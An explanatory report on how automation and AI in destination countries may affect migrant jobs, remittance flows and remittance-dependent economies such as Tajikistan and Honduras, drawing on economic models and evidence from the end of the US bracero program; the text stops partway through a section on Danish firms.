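# AI automation, labor migration and economies that depend on remittances

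## Migrant work, remittances and the economies that depend on them

Remittances are money that people working abroad send to their home country, mostly to relatives. There were about 304 million international migrants in mid-2024, or 3.7% of the world's population, according to the *World Migration Report 2026* from IOM, the United Nations' migration agency. Many of them left a poorer country (the sending country) for a job in a richer one (the destination country). They send part of their pay home in small, regular transfers, which in a few sending countries add up to more than the value of all exports.

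Countries that depend on remittances have an unusual stake in automation, the use of machines or software to do tasks that people used to do. A family in Tajikistan or Honduras can lose its main income because an employer in Moscow or Houston replaced a relative with a machine, even if no such machine is ever used in the family's own town.

### The size of the flows

The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances rural projects, put remittances to low- and middle-income countries at $728.6 billion in 2025, according to Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026). IFAD estimates that some 220 million migrants and members of diasporas support 1.1 billion relatives. Senders typically transfer $300 to $400 nine or ten times a year, or $2,700 to $4,000 in total. Dividing total remittances by the number of senders gives about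 $3,300, which is consistent with that range. Families spend around three quarters of the money on immediate needs such as food, shelter and utilities, so if remittances fell, they could cut little else before cutting these.

IFAD also compares remittances with foreign aid, which they exceed more than fourfold, and with foreign direct investment. Whether remittances exceed foreign direct investment depends on the measure. allAfrica (2026) reports a net investment inflow of about $379 billion for low- and middle-income countries in 2025, roughly half of remittances, but also reports $877 billion to $901 billion for "developing economies", which is more than remittances.

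Nearly half of the money goes to five countries. India received $150.7 billion in 2025, Mexico $64.4 billion, the Philippines $41.6 billion, Egypt $41.5 billion and Pakistan $40.5 billion, as allAfrica reported.

### Why the totals disagree

There are at least two sets of published figures for remittances in 2024. In December 2024, World Bank economists forecast $685 billion for low- and middle-income countries and $905 billion for the world (*In 2024, remittance flows to low- and middle-income countries*). The IOM report of 2026 repeats both numbers, still as forecasts. The World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home*, written after the year had ended, gives lower figures of $653 billion and $856 billion. The post doesn't explain the change, but the most likely reason is that data from central banks replaced the forecast.

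The estimate for India, however, was revised up, from $129 billion in December to $138 billion for the same year in the World Bank's *Tracking the changing role of foreign direct investment and remittances*. IOM used a figure close to the newer one, more than $137 billion, according to Daily Excelsior's *India remains top remittance recipient country in the world*. IOM's report therefore combines an old world total with a newer country figure. Comparing IFAD's 2025 total with the World Bank's 2024 total would be even worse, because growth would be 6% or 12% depending on which 2024 figure one used.

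The World Bank's remittance statistics include more than the money migrants send home. They add the pay of seasonal, border and other short-term workers to personal transfers, and even the pay of people who work for a foreign embassy in their own country, as Our World in Data's *Remittances* explains. Where a country reports nothing for a year, the Bank's statisticians may use the figure from the year before or after. The statistics miss most cash carried by hand and most transfers through informal dealers, and the Bank believes that the true total is higher than the official one. It leaves Yemen, Somalia and South Sudan out of its ranking of countries that depend on remittances because it doubts their data, even though remittances are Yemen's largest source of external finance, according to Sritharan, Ba Abbad and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging remittances for economic recovery in Yemen*.

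Recorded remittances can rise sharply when migrants change how they send money. Egypt's rose 29.6% to $47.3 billion in the year to June 2026, as Egyptians abroad moved their transfers back into the banking system (Diarra, 2026, *Egyptians Abroad Sent Home a Record US$47.3 Billion in a Single Year*). Some of that money had presumably reached families before through unrecorded channels. A similar shift could mask a real loss of migrant jobs. In *The Geography of Remittances*, a study for the Center for Global Development, Clemens (2026) judges that information on remittances has got worse in recent years, just as the flows have become more important.

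### The most dependent economies

India receives the most remittances, but they make up less than 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) of roughly $4 trillion. Here, an economy is remittance-dependent if its remittances equal at least 10% of its GDP. IFAD counts 23 countries above this threshold, and nine where remittances exceed all exports of goods and services (Ramesh, 2026, *Global remittances nearly double to record $729 billion over past decade*). The figures below come from different years, and the oldest is the one for Kyrgyzstan, from IOM's *Migration and Migrants*.

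| Country | Remittances as a share of GDP | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan | 45% | 2024 | World Bank |
| Tonga | 38% | 2024 | World Bank |
| Kyrgyzstan | 31% | 2022 | IOM |
| Honduras | 30% | 2025 | Global Issues |
| El Salvador | 28% | 2025 | Global Issues |
| Nicaragua | 27% | 2025 | Global Issues |
| Lebanon | 27% | 2024 | World Bank |
| Samoa | 26% | 2024 | World Bank |

### Where the money comes from, and from which jobs

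The World Bank estimated that in 2021 low- and middle-income countries received 56% of their remittances from high-income OECD members, 27% from other high-income countries, including the Gulf states, and 17% from one another. Researchers estimate the flow through each corridor, or pair of home and destination countries, by dividing the home country's total remittances among destinations based on the number of migrants in each and the incomes there and at home, according to the notes to the Migration Policy Institute's *Bilateral Remittance Flows*. This method would miss a fall in migrants' wages caused by automation if average income in the destination kept rising.

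Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan depend on remittances from Russia, where Central Asians work mainly in construction, transport and delivery, warehouses, street cleaning and markets. According to the World Bank, remittances to Central Asia recovered in 2024 mostly because of money sent from Russia.

The Gulf states employ millions of people from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal, Sri Lanka and the Philippines. Remittances from the United Arab Emirates alone reached $58 billion in 2024, second only to those from the United States, according to the World Bank. The development news outlet Devex described the typical migrants as construction workers, guards and maids. Others work as drivers, cleaners and hotel staff. India and the Philippines also receive money from many migrants whose jobs a bricklaying machine would not affect, such as Indian software engineers in the United States and Filipino nurses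 and sailors.

The third corridor runs from the United States, the source of $103 billion in remittances in 2024, to Mexico and Central America. Mexican and Central American migrants in the United States build houses, pick crops, pack meat, cook, clean and look after gardens. In Honduras, the money they send home pays for imports as well as groceries, since remittances bring in an estimated 56% of the country's foreign currency, according to a Honduran think tank (Silva Santos, 2026, *Honduran Think Tank Sees Remittances at 56%*).

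Demand for migrant workers, and their freedom to meet it, can change for reasons unrelated to automation, such as the 2026 Iran war near the Gulf states. In the United States, the reason is immigration policy. Many Central Americans there have temporary protected status, which lets people from countries hit by war or disaster stay and work. Wirtz (2026) warns in *A Remittance Crisis Looms in Central America* that its possible lapse puts billions of dollars in remittances at risk. Latin America and the Caribbean still received a record amount in 2025, with Mexico the main exception, and growth continued more slowly in 2026, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Remittances to Latin America and the Caribbean Ease After 2025 Surge* (2026). Any attempt to find an effect of automation in these data must first separate it from the effects of deportations and changes to work permits.

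In July 2025 the United States enacted a 1% tax on remittances, which took effect in January 2026. It covers transfers paid for with cash, a money order or a cashier's check, and exempts those from an American bank account or card. This is narrower than the tax on "all remittances", whether or not the sender is a citizen, that Helen Dempster of the Center for Global Development described. On a $300 transfer the tax is $3, compared with about $19 in fees at the world average of 6.4% reported by allAfrica. The tax's larger effect may be on remittance statistics, if senders switch to cards or informal dealers to avoid it.

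### What determines the amount

An identity, true by definition, splits a country's remittances into three factors:

remittances = migrants employed × average earnings × share of earnings sent home

Between 2016 and 2025, remittances rose 94% while the number of migrants from low- and middle-income countries rose 28%, according to IFAD figures reported by Global Issues. The average migrant therefore sent about 52% more dollars in 2025 than in 2016 (1.94 / 1.28 ≈ 1.52). US consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real increase was perhaps 13%.

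Even that may be too high, because it depends on the starting point. IFAD's figure for 2016 is $375.6 billion. The World Bank's figure for 2017 is $465 billion, after growth of 8.9%, which implies about $427 billion for 2016. From that base, the total grew by 71% and the amount per migrant grew by 33%, which is no more than prices rose. Some of the growth could also come from better recording. It is therefore hard to say whether the average migrant sends more in real terms than a decade ago, and the identity alone does not separate higher earnings from a larger share sent home.

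Automation abroad could reduce remittances through both job losses and lower wages. For example, a hypothetical country has a GDP of $15 billion and one million migrants abroad, who each earn $10,000 a year and send 30% of it home. Their remittances total $3 billion, or 20% of GDP. If automation in the destination country eliminates 20% of the migrants' jobs and lowers the wages of those still employed by 10%, remittances fall to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of their former level. The loss is $840 million, or 5.6% of GDP.

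The last number is the dependence ratio times the percentage fall (20% × 28%). The same shock would cost a country with Honduras's ratio 8.4% of GDP and one with Tajikistan's 12.6%, but India only about 1%. These figures are losses of household income, expressed as a share of GDP. GDP itself could fall by less, because families would buy fewer imports, or by more, if shops and builders lost their customers.

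Two of the example's assumptions are pessimistic. The first is that migrants who lose their jobs send nothing, though in practice some would find other work at lower pay. The second is that the share of wages sent home stays at 30%, though migrants might send a larger share. Pedro de Vasconcelos, who manages IFAD's work on remittances, told reporters that families' needs tend to keep flows steady in a crisis, according to Global Issues. However, to make up the whole loss in the example, the remaining migrants would have to send almost 42% of their reduced wages.

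### How automation abroad reaches a sending country

Automation affects remittances most directly through migrants' jobs. When a machine takes over a task, demand for the workers who did it falls, which economists call the displacement effect. But automation also lowers production costs and raises incomes, which increases demand for workers in other tasks (the productivity effect). If robots laid bricks at half the cost, a city might put up more buildings and hire more electricians and cleaners. Whether migrants benefit depends on which effect is larger and whether they can get the new jobs, since a visa often ties a worker to one employer or trade.

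Automation can also affect migrant-sending countries through their exports. A firm that moved its factory abroad for cheap labor has less reason to stay once robots do the work, and may bring production back to a rich country (reshoring). Perhaps more often, it would expand at home instead of building its next plant in Mexico or Bangladesh. But a firm that grows because of its robots may also buy more parts and materials from abroad.

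Service exports are similarly exposed. In business process outsourcing (BPO), workers in one country do call center, back-office and similar work for firms in another. The Philippines has both a large BPO industry and millions of workers abroad, so it could lose income from both at once, and returning migrants would face a weaker job market.

Finally, automation makes machines, goods and software cheaper, which benefits every country that imports them, including those with no technology industry. The profits go to the owners of the technology, who live mostly in a few rich countries and China. A sending country could therefore gain from cheaper imports while losing income from migrant work, and the gains might not reach the families that lost their remittances.

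### Industrial robots, generative AI and physical AI

Much confusion in this debate comes from applying a finding about one technology to jobs that only another could do. An industrial robot is a programmable arm, usually fixed to a factory floor, that welds, paints or moves parts by repeating set motions in a space engineers have arranged around it. Factories have used these robots for decades, so economists have long records of their effects in manufacturing. Those records are relevant to goods exports and migrant factory workers, but have very little relevance to domestic workers, such as maids in Dubai.

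Generative AI produces text, code, images or speech, so it mainly affects work done on a computer, including business process outsourcing (BPO) and the work of professionals such as Indian engineers in the United States. Because it is software, it can spread through an industry within months.

The jobs that sustain Tajikistan, Honduras and most of the Gulf corridor are manual, and people do them in places that change from day to day, such as building sites, fields and strangers' kitchens. Automating these jobs takes physical AI, which controls robots or vehicles. Someone has to build, ship and maintain each machine, and it has to cost less than the worker it replaces, which is hard where a migrant earns $10,000 a year. A score of AI exposure (how much of a job's work current AI could technically do or speed up) is of little use for Tajikistan if it covers only jobs inside the country, because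 so much of the country's income comes from building sites and warehouses in Russia.

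## What economic models predict for migrant jobs and for poorer countries

Economists who model automation usually treat a job as a set of tasks. A bricklayer in Dubai unloads pallets, mixes mortar, lays bricks, cuts them to fit around windows and cleans up. A machine may do one of these tasks well and the rest not at all. The employer will automate a task if a machine does it for less than the bricklayer does, which depends on how productive the machine is at that task and how much the bricklayer earns.

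Low wages can protect jobs from automation. *Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) models an economy in which workers differ in skill, tasks differ in complexity, and firms give each task to a worker or to capital (machines and software), whichever is cheaper. If wages at the bottom are low enough, firms automate tasks of medium complexity and leave the simplest ones to people. This fits the record of rich countries, where workers in the middle of the pay scale lost the most. The more common, technical explanation is that much manual work relies on skills people cannot put into words, so nobody could program a machine to do it. Acemoglu and Loebbing consider the two explanations complementary.

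The risks migrants face depend on why their jobs have not been automated. If a hotel cleaner keeps her job because no robot can clean a bathroom, she is safe until the technology improves. If she keeps it because she is cheap, she could also lose it when her pay rises. In the model, a minimum wage or a smaller supply of low-skilled workers raises pay at the bottom and makes firms more likely to automate the simplest tasks too. Deporting migrants could thus speed up the automation of the jobs they leave behind. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) takes up a related argument by the economist Lant Pritchett that rich countries, by restricting immigration, keep low-skilled wages far above what the world's supply of such workers would justify, and so give inventors too strong a reason to automate low-skilled work.

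In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, automation spreads from tasks of middling complexity to all simpler ones as machines get cheaper, and the lowest-paid workers then lose the most. They fitted the model to American wages since 1980 and simulated what might come next. Another fall in the cost of capital as large as that of 1980–2016 would increase inequality more than the first did. AI, which they represent as machines becoming productive at tasks that people still do, would increase inequality further and hurt low-skilled workers more.

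The simulation ranks all tasks on a single scale of complexity, so it doesn't distinguish software that writes reports from robots that mop floors. Generative AI mostly does office tasks, many of them well paid, so the warning about low-skilled workers probably applies more to physical AI. The simulation also covers only one economy, with no migration or remittances.

### When demand for migrants falls, and when it rises

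Suppose a builder in the Gulf sells 1,000 small houses a year at $20,000 each. Each house takes 1,000 hours of migrant labor at $5 an hour, or $5,000, and the other $15,000 pays for materials, design and office staff. The price rises and falls with costs, and a 1% fall in the price raises sales by 1.5%.

In one case, the builder rents a bricklaying machine for $900 per house. It replaces 300 hours of migrant labor that cost $1,500, so the price falls by $600. In the other case, software takes over part of the design, ordering and paperwork, which saves $2,000 per house and replaces no migrants.

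| | Before | Bricklaying machine | Office software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a house | $20,000 | $19,400 | $18,000 |
| Houses sold per year | 1,000 | 1,045 | 1,150 |
| Migrant hours per house | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Total migrant hours | 1,000,000 | 731,500 | 1,150,000 |

The machine reduces demand for migrant workers by 27%, while the software raises it by 15%. Both technologies have a productivity effect because they make houses cheaper, but only the machine displaces migrants. The builder would have to sell 43% more houses (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43) to keep them all employed, and a 3% price cut won't increase sales that much. The price falls so little because automating low-paid work saves little money per hour of work lost, so the productivity effect is weak in the low-paid jobs that many migrants do.

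The same machine can spread in one migration corridor but not in another because wages differ. The Gulf builder would pay at most $1,500 per house for it. A builder in Houston who pays $20 an hour would spend $6,000 on the same 300 hours of labor, and could save money by renting the machine even at $4,500 per house.

In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, much cheaper machines would help workers more than slightly cheaper ones, because productivity gains accelerate as capital gets cheaper. The worst effects on wages therefore come early. This result assumes that capital is supplied at constant cost and that markets are competitive.

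Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation* describes "ripple effects", through which automation also changes the wages of workers whose own tasks have not been automated. For instance, if the builder's former office clerks look for jobs in shops and kitchens, they may push down the pay of migrants there. In the long run, investors add capital until the interest rate returns to its old level, and in this model the productivity effect then outweighs displacement. But a migrant whose visa depends on his job may have to go home long before that.

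### Why richer customers hire more migrants

Automating office or factory work can also raise demand for migrants in businesses that don't use the new technology. When managers and engineers earn more as a result, they eat out more often, hire cleaners and nannies, and have their houses extended. Firms can't move this work to countries with lower wages because it has to be done locally, but they can hire migrants from those countries.

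In *Offshoring, Automation, Low-Skilled Immigration, and Labor Market Polarization*, Mandelman and Zlate (2022) use this mechanism to explain a puzzle in the American labor market. Employment had shifted from middle-skill occupations to high-skill and low-skill ones, yet wages in low-skill occupations stayed low. Low-skill employment did not grow among workers born in the United States, because immigrants had filled the new jobs.

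An earlier version, *Offshoring, Low-skilled Immigration, and Labor Market Polarization* (Mandelman and Zlate, 2016), models two large economies that trade with each other, and a small third economy, called South, that borders the first and supplies it with low-skilled migrants. When offshoring gets cheaper, firms send middle-skill tasks abroad, while the most skilled workers sell their work worldwide and earn more. They spend part of the extra income on local services. Service wages start to rise, so more people from South find migrating worth the cost, and their arrival holds wages down again. Native workers respond by training for better jobs. The 2022 version adds automation, which also hurts middle-skill workers and benefits high-skill ones.

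This is mostly good for the sending country. More migrants find work and each earns about as much as before, so total remittances should rise roughly in line with the number of jobs. Mandelman and Zlate note that their results agree with Mishra's (2007) finding that emigration raises wages in the country of origin. If migrants instead lost their jobs and came home, their families would lose the remittances and their neighbors might face lower wages.

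Migrants are central to this model, although its main results are about American workers. Those results depend on the assumptions that only low-skilled people can do manual services and that neither offshoring nor automation affects these jobs directly. This was reasonable for the three decades the data cover, when automation meant computers and industrial robots. Basso, Peri and Rahman (2017), who studied computers in the United States in *Computerization and Immigration*, also concluded that technology attracts low-skilled migrants. Physical AI that could clean, cook or build would remove manual service jobs' protection from automation.

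Generative AI could weaken this mechanism, which depends on rising incomes among high-skilled customers. If AI does the work of lawyers and programmers for less money, some of them will stop hiring cleaners. The gains go to the AI's owners and to people who buy cheaper legal advice, but the owners may live in another city or country, and one billionaire hires fewer nannies than a thousand lawyers do. Demand for migrants in a given city therefore depends on who receives the gains from AI, even if robots never clean houses.

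### More people who want to leave

Automation can change how many people want to emigrate as well as how many jobs are available to them. Zhou and Tyers (2019), in *Implications of Automation for Global Migration*, modeled a world economy in which populations age and grow at different rates and people migrate in response to real wages. They expect AI-driven automation to hurt low-skilled workers everywhere, but most in young regions with high birth rates, where the low-skilled workforce is growing comparatively fast. This would make more people in those regions want to emigrate.

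Remittances can fall even when emigration rises. If the number of migrants at work rose by 10% but automation and competition among them cut their average earnings by 15%, remittances would fall by 6.5% (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935). If destination countries do not issue more visas, the extra pressure to emigrate leads to longer queues at recruitment agencies, higher recruitment fees or more illegal crossings.

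Zhou and Tyers also looked at what happens when countries admit more skilled migrants. Skilled wages in different regions move closer together, but global wage inequality rises, mainly because skilled workers become scarcer in the developing regions they leave. Those who stay then earn much more than their unskilled neighbors. Zhou and Tyers call their analysis preliminary. They model migration explicitly and report results for wages and flows of people, but give no headline estimate for remittances. The result about emigration assumes that AI reduces the share of income going to low-skilled workers and that people move when wages elsewhere are better.

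### Robots draw capital to rich countries

People who stay in their home country can also lose from automation abroad. *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2022) models a rich and a poor region in which "robots" become more productive. The term covers any capital that closely substitutes for labor, including AI software.

In the longer working paper, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) make the regions identical except that the rich one is more productive overall. They set its GDP per person at 15 times that of the poor one, the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. Because wages are higher in the rich region, firms there use more robots. How many more depends on the elasticity of substitution between robots and labor, σ, which measures how readily firms switch to robots when labor becomes more expensive:

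robots per worker (rich) / robots per worker (poor) = (wage in rich region / wage in poor region)^σ

If wages are 10 times as high in the rich region, its firms use 10 times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, 100 times as many when σ is 2, and 1,000 times as many when σ is 3.

The economists then double the productivity of robots in the model. When σ is 1, robots earn the same share of income in both regions, and both grow by the same percentage. When σ is 3, GDP per person in the rich region eventually rises by about 39%. The poor region also gains in the long run, but less, because it had few robots to improve.

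During the transition, the poor region can become poorer in absolute terms. Better robots raise the return on investment in the rich region, so savings flow there from the poor region, whose capital stock shrinks. With σ at 3, the poor region's GDP falls for a time, and its wages fall more than wages in the rich region. It later earns interest on what it lent. A ban on moving capital abroad would prevent most of the damage but eliminate almost all of the long-run gain in consumption.

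In the model, one household per region receives both the lower wages and the interest. This makes the trade-off look better than it would be in Honduras, where people who could buy shares in an American robot maker generally don't live on a day laborer's wage.

Another version of the model has two goods and both skilled and unskilled workers, and robots replace only the unskilled workers. The poor region specializes in the good that takes more unskilled labor. Robots make this good cheaper, so the poor region earns less for its exports, and its GDP can fall permanently.

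All of this requires σ to be greater than 1, and the divergence grows with σ. *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?* (World Economic Forum, 2020), a summary for general readers, says the results depend on whether robots really substitute for workers. It presents evidence from manufacturing in 43 countries in 2010, where 1% higher wages went with about 1.65% more industrial robots per worker. From this and similar data it infers a σ of roughly 1.5 to 3, without claiming a rigorous estimate. The relationship may exaggerate the effect of wages, because rich countries also build more cars, and car factories use many robots whatever they pay. The data also cover only factories.

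Workers in this model cannot cross borders, so it has neither migrants nor remittances. Alonso and colleagues mention in a footnote that letting unskilled workers move to rich countries could reduce the divergence. But in their version with two kinds of workers and one good, unskilled wages can fall when robots replace unskilled labor easily enough, and they fall further in the rich region, where migrants work, because firms there invest in more robots. A Salvadoran roofer in Texas would then lose a larger share of his pay than his brother in El Salvador. He would probably still earn several times as much, but he would gain less from migrating and could send less money home.

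Mandelman and Zlate assume that machines cannot replace low-skilled service workers, whereas in the two-skill models of Alonso and colleagues, unskilled workers are the easiest to replace. This one difference leads to nearly opposite forecasts for the same people. Which forecast fits the next decade better depends on whether physical AI becomes good and cheap enough to do manual work outside factories.

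Using the same machines as rich countries may not help workers in poor countries. VoxEU's *Simulating future global automation its consequences and evaluating policy options* describes a model with many regions in which automation is not quite profitable in India. If the government forced firms to adopt it, India's GDP would rise by up to 1.5%, partly because capital would come in and poorer workers would work longer hours. But the average worker would be significantly worse off, and firms would go back to the old technology as soon as the government let them.

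### What a country that sells labor can buy

A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. If they get worse, the country must export more to import the same amount of food or fuel. Korinek and Stiglitz show how technology that makes the world richer can worsen the terms of trade of a country whose main asset is cheap labor.

In their model, a developing country turns its labor into simple goods, such as textiles, and trades them for consumer goods. World output is

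Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is the world's supply of raw labor and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Automation raises α. Firms adopt the new technology only if it increases output, so total income grows, but labor receives a smaller share of it. Whether workers end up with more or less depends on how much capital the world has for each worker. In the model's units, firms adopt the technology when K/L is above 1, and it lowers wages if K/L is below e^(1/(1−α)).

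With α at 0.40, that threshold is about 5.3. If automation raises α to 0.45 and K/L is 3, world output rises by 5.6% but wages fall by 3.2%. If K/L is 10, output rises by 12.2%, enough for wages to rise by 2.9% despite labor's smaller share. These units are arbitrary, so real-world figures for capital per worker can't be compared directly with the threshold.

The developing country in the model owns only labor, so its income rises or falls with the wage. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that workers' incomes could fall below subsistence in a densely populated country that sells textiles and imports food. Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their trade model, robots help rich-country firms expand, and those firms then buy more inputs from poorer countries.

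The formal model has no migrants or remittances, but it fits a remittance-dependent economy well. Tajikistan exports labor directly rather than exporting goods made with it, such as shirts. The wage a Tajik earns in Moscow, measured by the flour and fuel it buys his family, works like the country's terms of trade. If technology lowers that wage, the country becomes poorer even if its farms and workshops produce as much as before.

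Alonso and colleagues find no divergence when σ is 1, whereas Korinek and Stiglitz find losses with a production function that also has an elasticity of 1. Their definitions of automation differ. For Alonso and colleagues, robots get better at what they do while the form of the technology stays the same. Korinek and Stiglitz change α itself, which in effect moves tasks from workers to machines, and they assume the developing country has no capital through which it could share the gains. Their result therefore depends less on a fixed elasticity than on which tasks machines take over and who owns the machines.

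Workers may fare better in the long run, because higher returns lead people to save and invest more, and the extra capital raises the productivity of labor. If capital and labor were the only inputs, and the long-run interest rate did not change, workers would always gain eventually. But production also needs land and natural resources, which people cannot accumulate as they do capital. If these are scarce enough, their owners can take all the gains and more, leaving workers permanently worse off. Skilled workers could gain at the expense of unskilled workers in the same way.

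In the extreme case, machines are perfect substitutes for workers, as they might be with advanced AI, and the cost of a machine sets a ceiling on the wage. If a household robot that did everything a maid does cost $4,000 a year to own and run, no employer would pay a maid more than that. In the model, the long-run gains all go to the owners of natural resources. An oil-rich Gulf state could therefore grow much richer while employing far fewer people from Nepal or Bangladesh.

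The Gulf states could also lose. Korinek and Stiglitz apply the same reasoning to AI that saves natural resources, for instance by making transport more efficient, and find that exporters of those resources can become poorer in absolute terms. They acknowledge that data centers use a lot of energy but expect total energy demand to fall. If they are right about oil, Russia and the Gulf would have less to spend on construction, and migrant builders from Central and South Asia would lose work even if no machine took over their tasks.

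### Winner-takes-all markets

The models above mostly assume competition, under which cheaper production lowers prices and poor countries benefit as buyers. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that AI markets will work this way. A developer spends a lot to create an AI system and almost nothing to serve one more user, so a single firm can supply a huge market. Firms with many users also collect more data to improve their products. Both make it hard for new competitors to enter, so the leading firms can keep prices high.

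The same could happen to countries. Research tends to cluster in a few places, and Korinek and Stiglitz fear that the leaders in AI could become "superstar countries" that collect most of the profits. They add that private firms hold much of the knowledge about AI, whereas governments paid for much of the research behind earlier technologies and made it freely available. They make this argument without a formal model or an estimate of how large the profits would be. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) does model the bargaining power of foreign AI suppliers, though for countries that import AI agents to do office work.

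A government can tax the winners from automation and compensate the losers within its own country. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this between countries on the necessary scale, and that voters in rich countries would be unlikely to support it. Remittances cross borders, but only because employers need migrants' labor. A family in Honduras can share in the wages of a son working in Houston, but not in the profits of the company that replaces him with a machine.

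## What employers did when migrant labor was cut off or increased

The models differ on how easily machines can take over migrants' work. One way to find out is to look at what employers did when the number of migrants they could hire suddenly changed.

Firms choose workers and machines together, so a correlation between migrant labor and automation across places does not show which caused which. Suppose the factories in one town get a lot of new orders, and in the same year they hire migrants and buy robots. A researcher who compared this town with less busy towns might wrongly conclude that hiring migrants led the factories to buy robots.

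Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which an event outside employers' control, such as a new law or a war abroad, changes the supply of migrants much more in some places than in others. If the places were developing in similar ways beforehand, economists can use the barely affected ones to estimate what would have happened in the others without the event.

### The end of the bracero program

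From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico let Mexican workers, known as braceros, take seasonal jobs on American farms. At its height the program supplied almost half a million workers a year, typically on contracts of six weeks to six months. In March 1962 the Kennedy administration sharply raised the wage farmers had to pay braceros, and the Johnson administration ended the program on December 31, 1964. The main aim was to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers.

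In 1966 the Secretary of Labor claimed that ending the bracero program had created tens of thousands of jobs for Americans. His evidence was that seasonal farm employment had risen in three states, but he did not check whether it had also risen in states that never had braceros.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) made that comparison half a century later in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*. They collected records from government archives to work out how much each state had relied on braceros in 1955. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros made up more than 20% of hired seasonal farm workers. The other states had a smaller share or none.

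Farm wages in the states most dependent on braceros followed much the same path as in states with few braceros, and in both groups they rose more slowly than in states with none. The estimate by Clemens and colleagues implies a 2.5% fall in wages in a state where braceros were 30% of the workforce, with a margin of error from a 6% fall to a 1% rise. That range rules out two predictions for such a state. Wages should have risen by about 12% if farms had kept growing the same crops in the same way, and by about 3% if farmers could buy more of the equipment they already used but not switch to a new kind.

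They also found no increase in the employment of American farm workers, but that result is less precise. Their margin of error includes a gain of more than 20% in such a state.

Clemens and colleagues think it unlikely that farmers replaced the braceros with undocumented Mexican workers, at least in the first years. The authorities recorded more than 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 as having returned home, and border arrests did not rise much after the program ended.

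### Why wages did not rise

A hypothetical example shows how a quarter of the workers can leave without any effect on wages. A county grows 1,000 acres of tomatoes. Picking 100 acres takes ten workers by hand, or five workers and a harvesting machine that costs $5,000 a season to rent. The machine replaces five workers, so renting it saves money once a worker costs more than $1,000 a season, and farmers won't pay more than that as long as they can get machines. With 80 workers, they pick 600 acres by hand and 400 by machine. If 20 workers leave, they pick 200 acres by hand and 800 by machine, and the remaining 60 workers still earn $1,000 each.

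Tomato-harvesting machines that roughly doubled the harvest per worker had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few California growers used them while they could hire braceros. Growers adopted the machines rapidly as soon as the bracero program ended. In Ohio, which had almost no braceros, mechanization did not speed up. Clemens and colleagues found weaker signs of the same response in cotton harvesting and in preparing fields for sugar beets.

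In congressional votes, support for the program collapsed in 1963 only among representatives of states that did not depend on it. This is evidence against the idea that the machines came first and growers stopped defending the program because they no longer needed the workers.

Farmers could not buy a comparable machine for most other crops that relied on braceros. Clemens and colleagues tracked the output of six of these crops: asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, pickling cucumbers and citrus. For five of the six, production in bracero states fell far behind production elsewhere and stayed behind. Tomato and cotton production dipped only briefly. Some growers presumably planted other crops or left land idle, as the economists' model predicts when labor becomes too expensive for a crop.

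In that model, wages can rise where no machine is available, until the crop is no longer worth growing. An older study of winter melons, summarized in Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017), fits this. It estimated that wages rose by 67% and that farms hired many more American workers, while total employment fell by 22% and production by 23%. Melon prices rose by only 6%. So American workers probably gained in some crops, even though the average farm wage in bracero states showed no effect.

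Pickle growers in Michigan planted fewer cucumbers in 1965 and 1966, then expanded again in 1967 as more of them began using a mechanical harvester, according to a second study that Working Immigrants describes.

### Inventors responded too

Tomato growers could switch quickly because the harvester already existed. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, asked whether the loss of the braceros also led to new inventions. In theory, it could have encouraged or discouraged invention, depending on the technology. A harvester replaces workers, so it is more useful when workers are scarce. A better fertilizer raises output for a given number of workers, and a farm with fewer workers may have less use for it.

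San searched patent texts for the names of 16 crops and found 2,563 American patents for harvesting and mowing filed between 1948 and 1985. In 1964, foreign workers did 55% of the seasonal work in lettuce and 2% in tobacco. After the program ended, each additional percentage point of foreign labor in a crop was associated with 3.3% more patents for that crop, relative to its earlier level, and ten additional points with about 39% more.

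The response was larger for tasks that required more labor. It was strong for harvesting, which took about half of all working hours, but small for cultivation and absent for soil preparation. This supports the view that inventors were trying to save labor, since a general boom in farm technology would have affected all three tasks.

Some of the patents came so soon after 1964 that the inventions must have been almost ready. But the gap in patents between crops was still there 15 to 20 years later, so the shortage probably also led to inventions nobody had started on before. Reopening the program in 1980 would therefore not have brought back all of the old jobs for Mexican workers. However, patents are only a rough guide to the number of jobs, since many patented machines never work well enough to sell.

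Farm owners lost out despite the new machines. San found that land values in the counties that had depended most on braceros fell relative to other counties in the bracero states and did not recover. This is what one would expect if farmers turned to machines only because they could no longer hire Mexicans.

### When more migrants arrived

If a shortage of migrants leads employers to buy machines, more migrants should lead them to buy fewer. In *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity*, Lewis (2011) tested this for automated manufacturing equipment in American factories. Immigrants tend to settle where people from their country already live, so the immigration wave of the 1980s and 1990s increased the number of less-skilled workers much faster in some cities than in others. Factories in the cities with faster increases added significantly less machinery per unit of output.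 The machines replaced the least-skilled workers but increased the need for workers with mid-level skills.

An earlier version, Lewis's *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique*, used surveys from 1988 and 1993 to compare factories within the same narrow industries. Factories still used less automation where less-skilled workers were more plentiful, so the pattern is unlikely to have arisen only because immigrant cities had more clothing factories and fewer car plants.

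The most detailed evidence on robots comes from Denmark. *Automation and Low-Skill Labor* (Mann and Pozzoli, 2022) studied Danish firms from 1995 to 2019. Over this period, the share of workers from non-Western countries rose from about 1.5% to almost 8%, and the firms' robot imports rose from 112 to 471 a year. These national totals alone would suggest that robot use rises with migrant employment.

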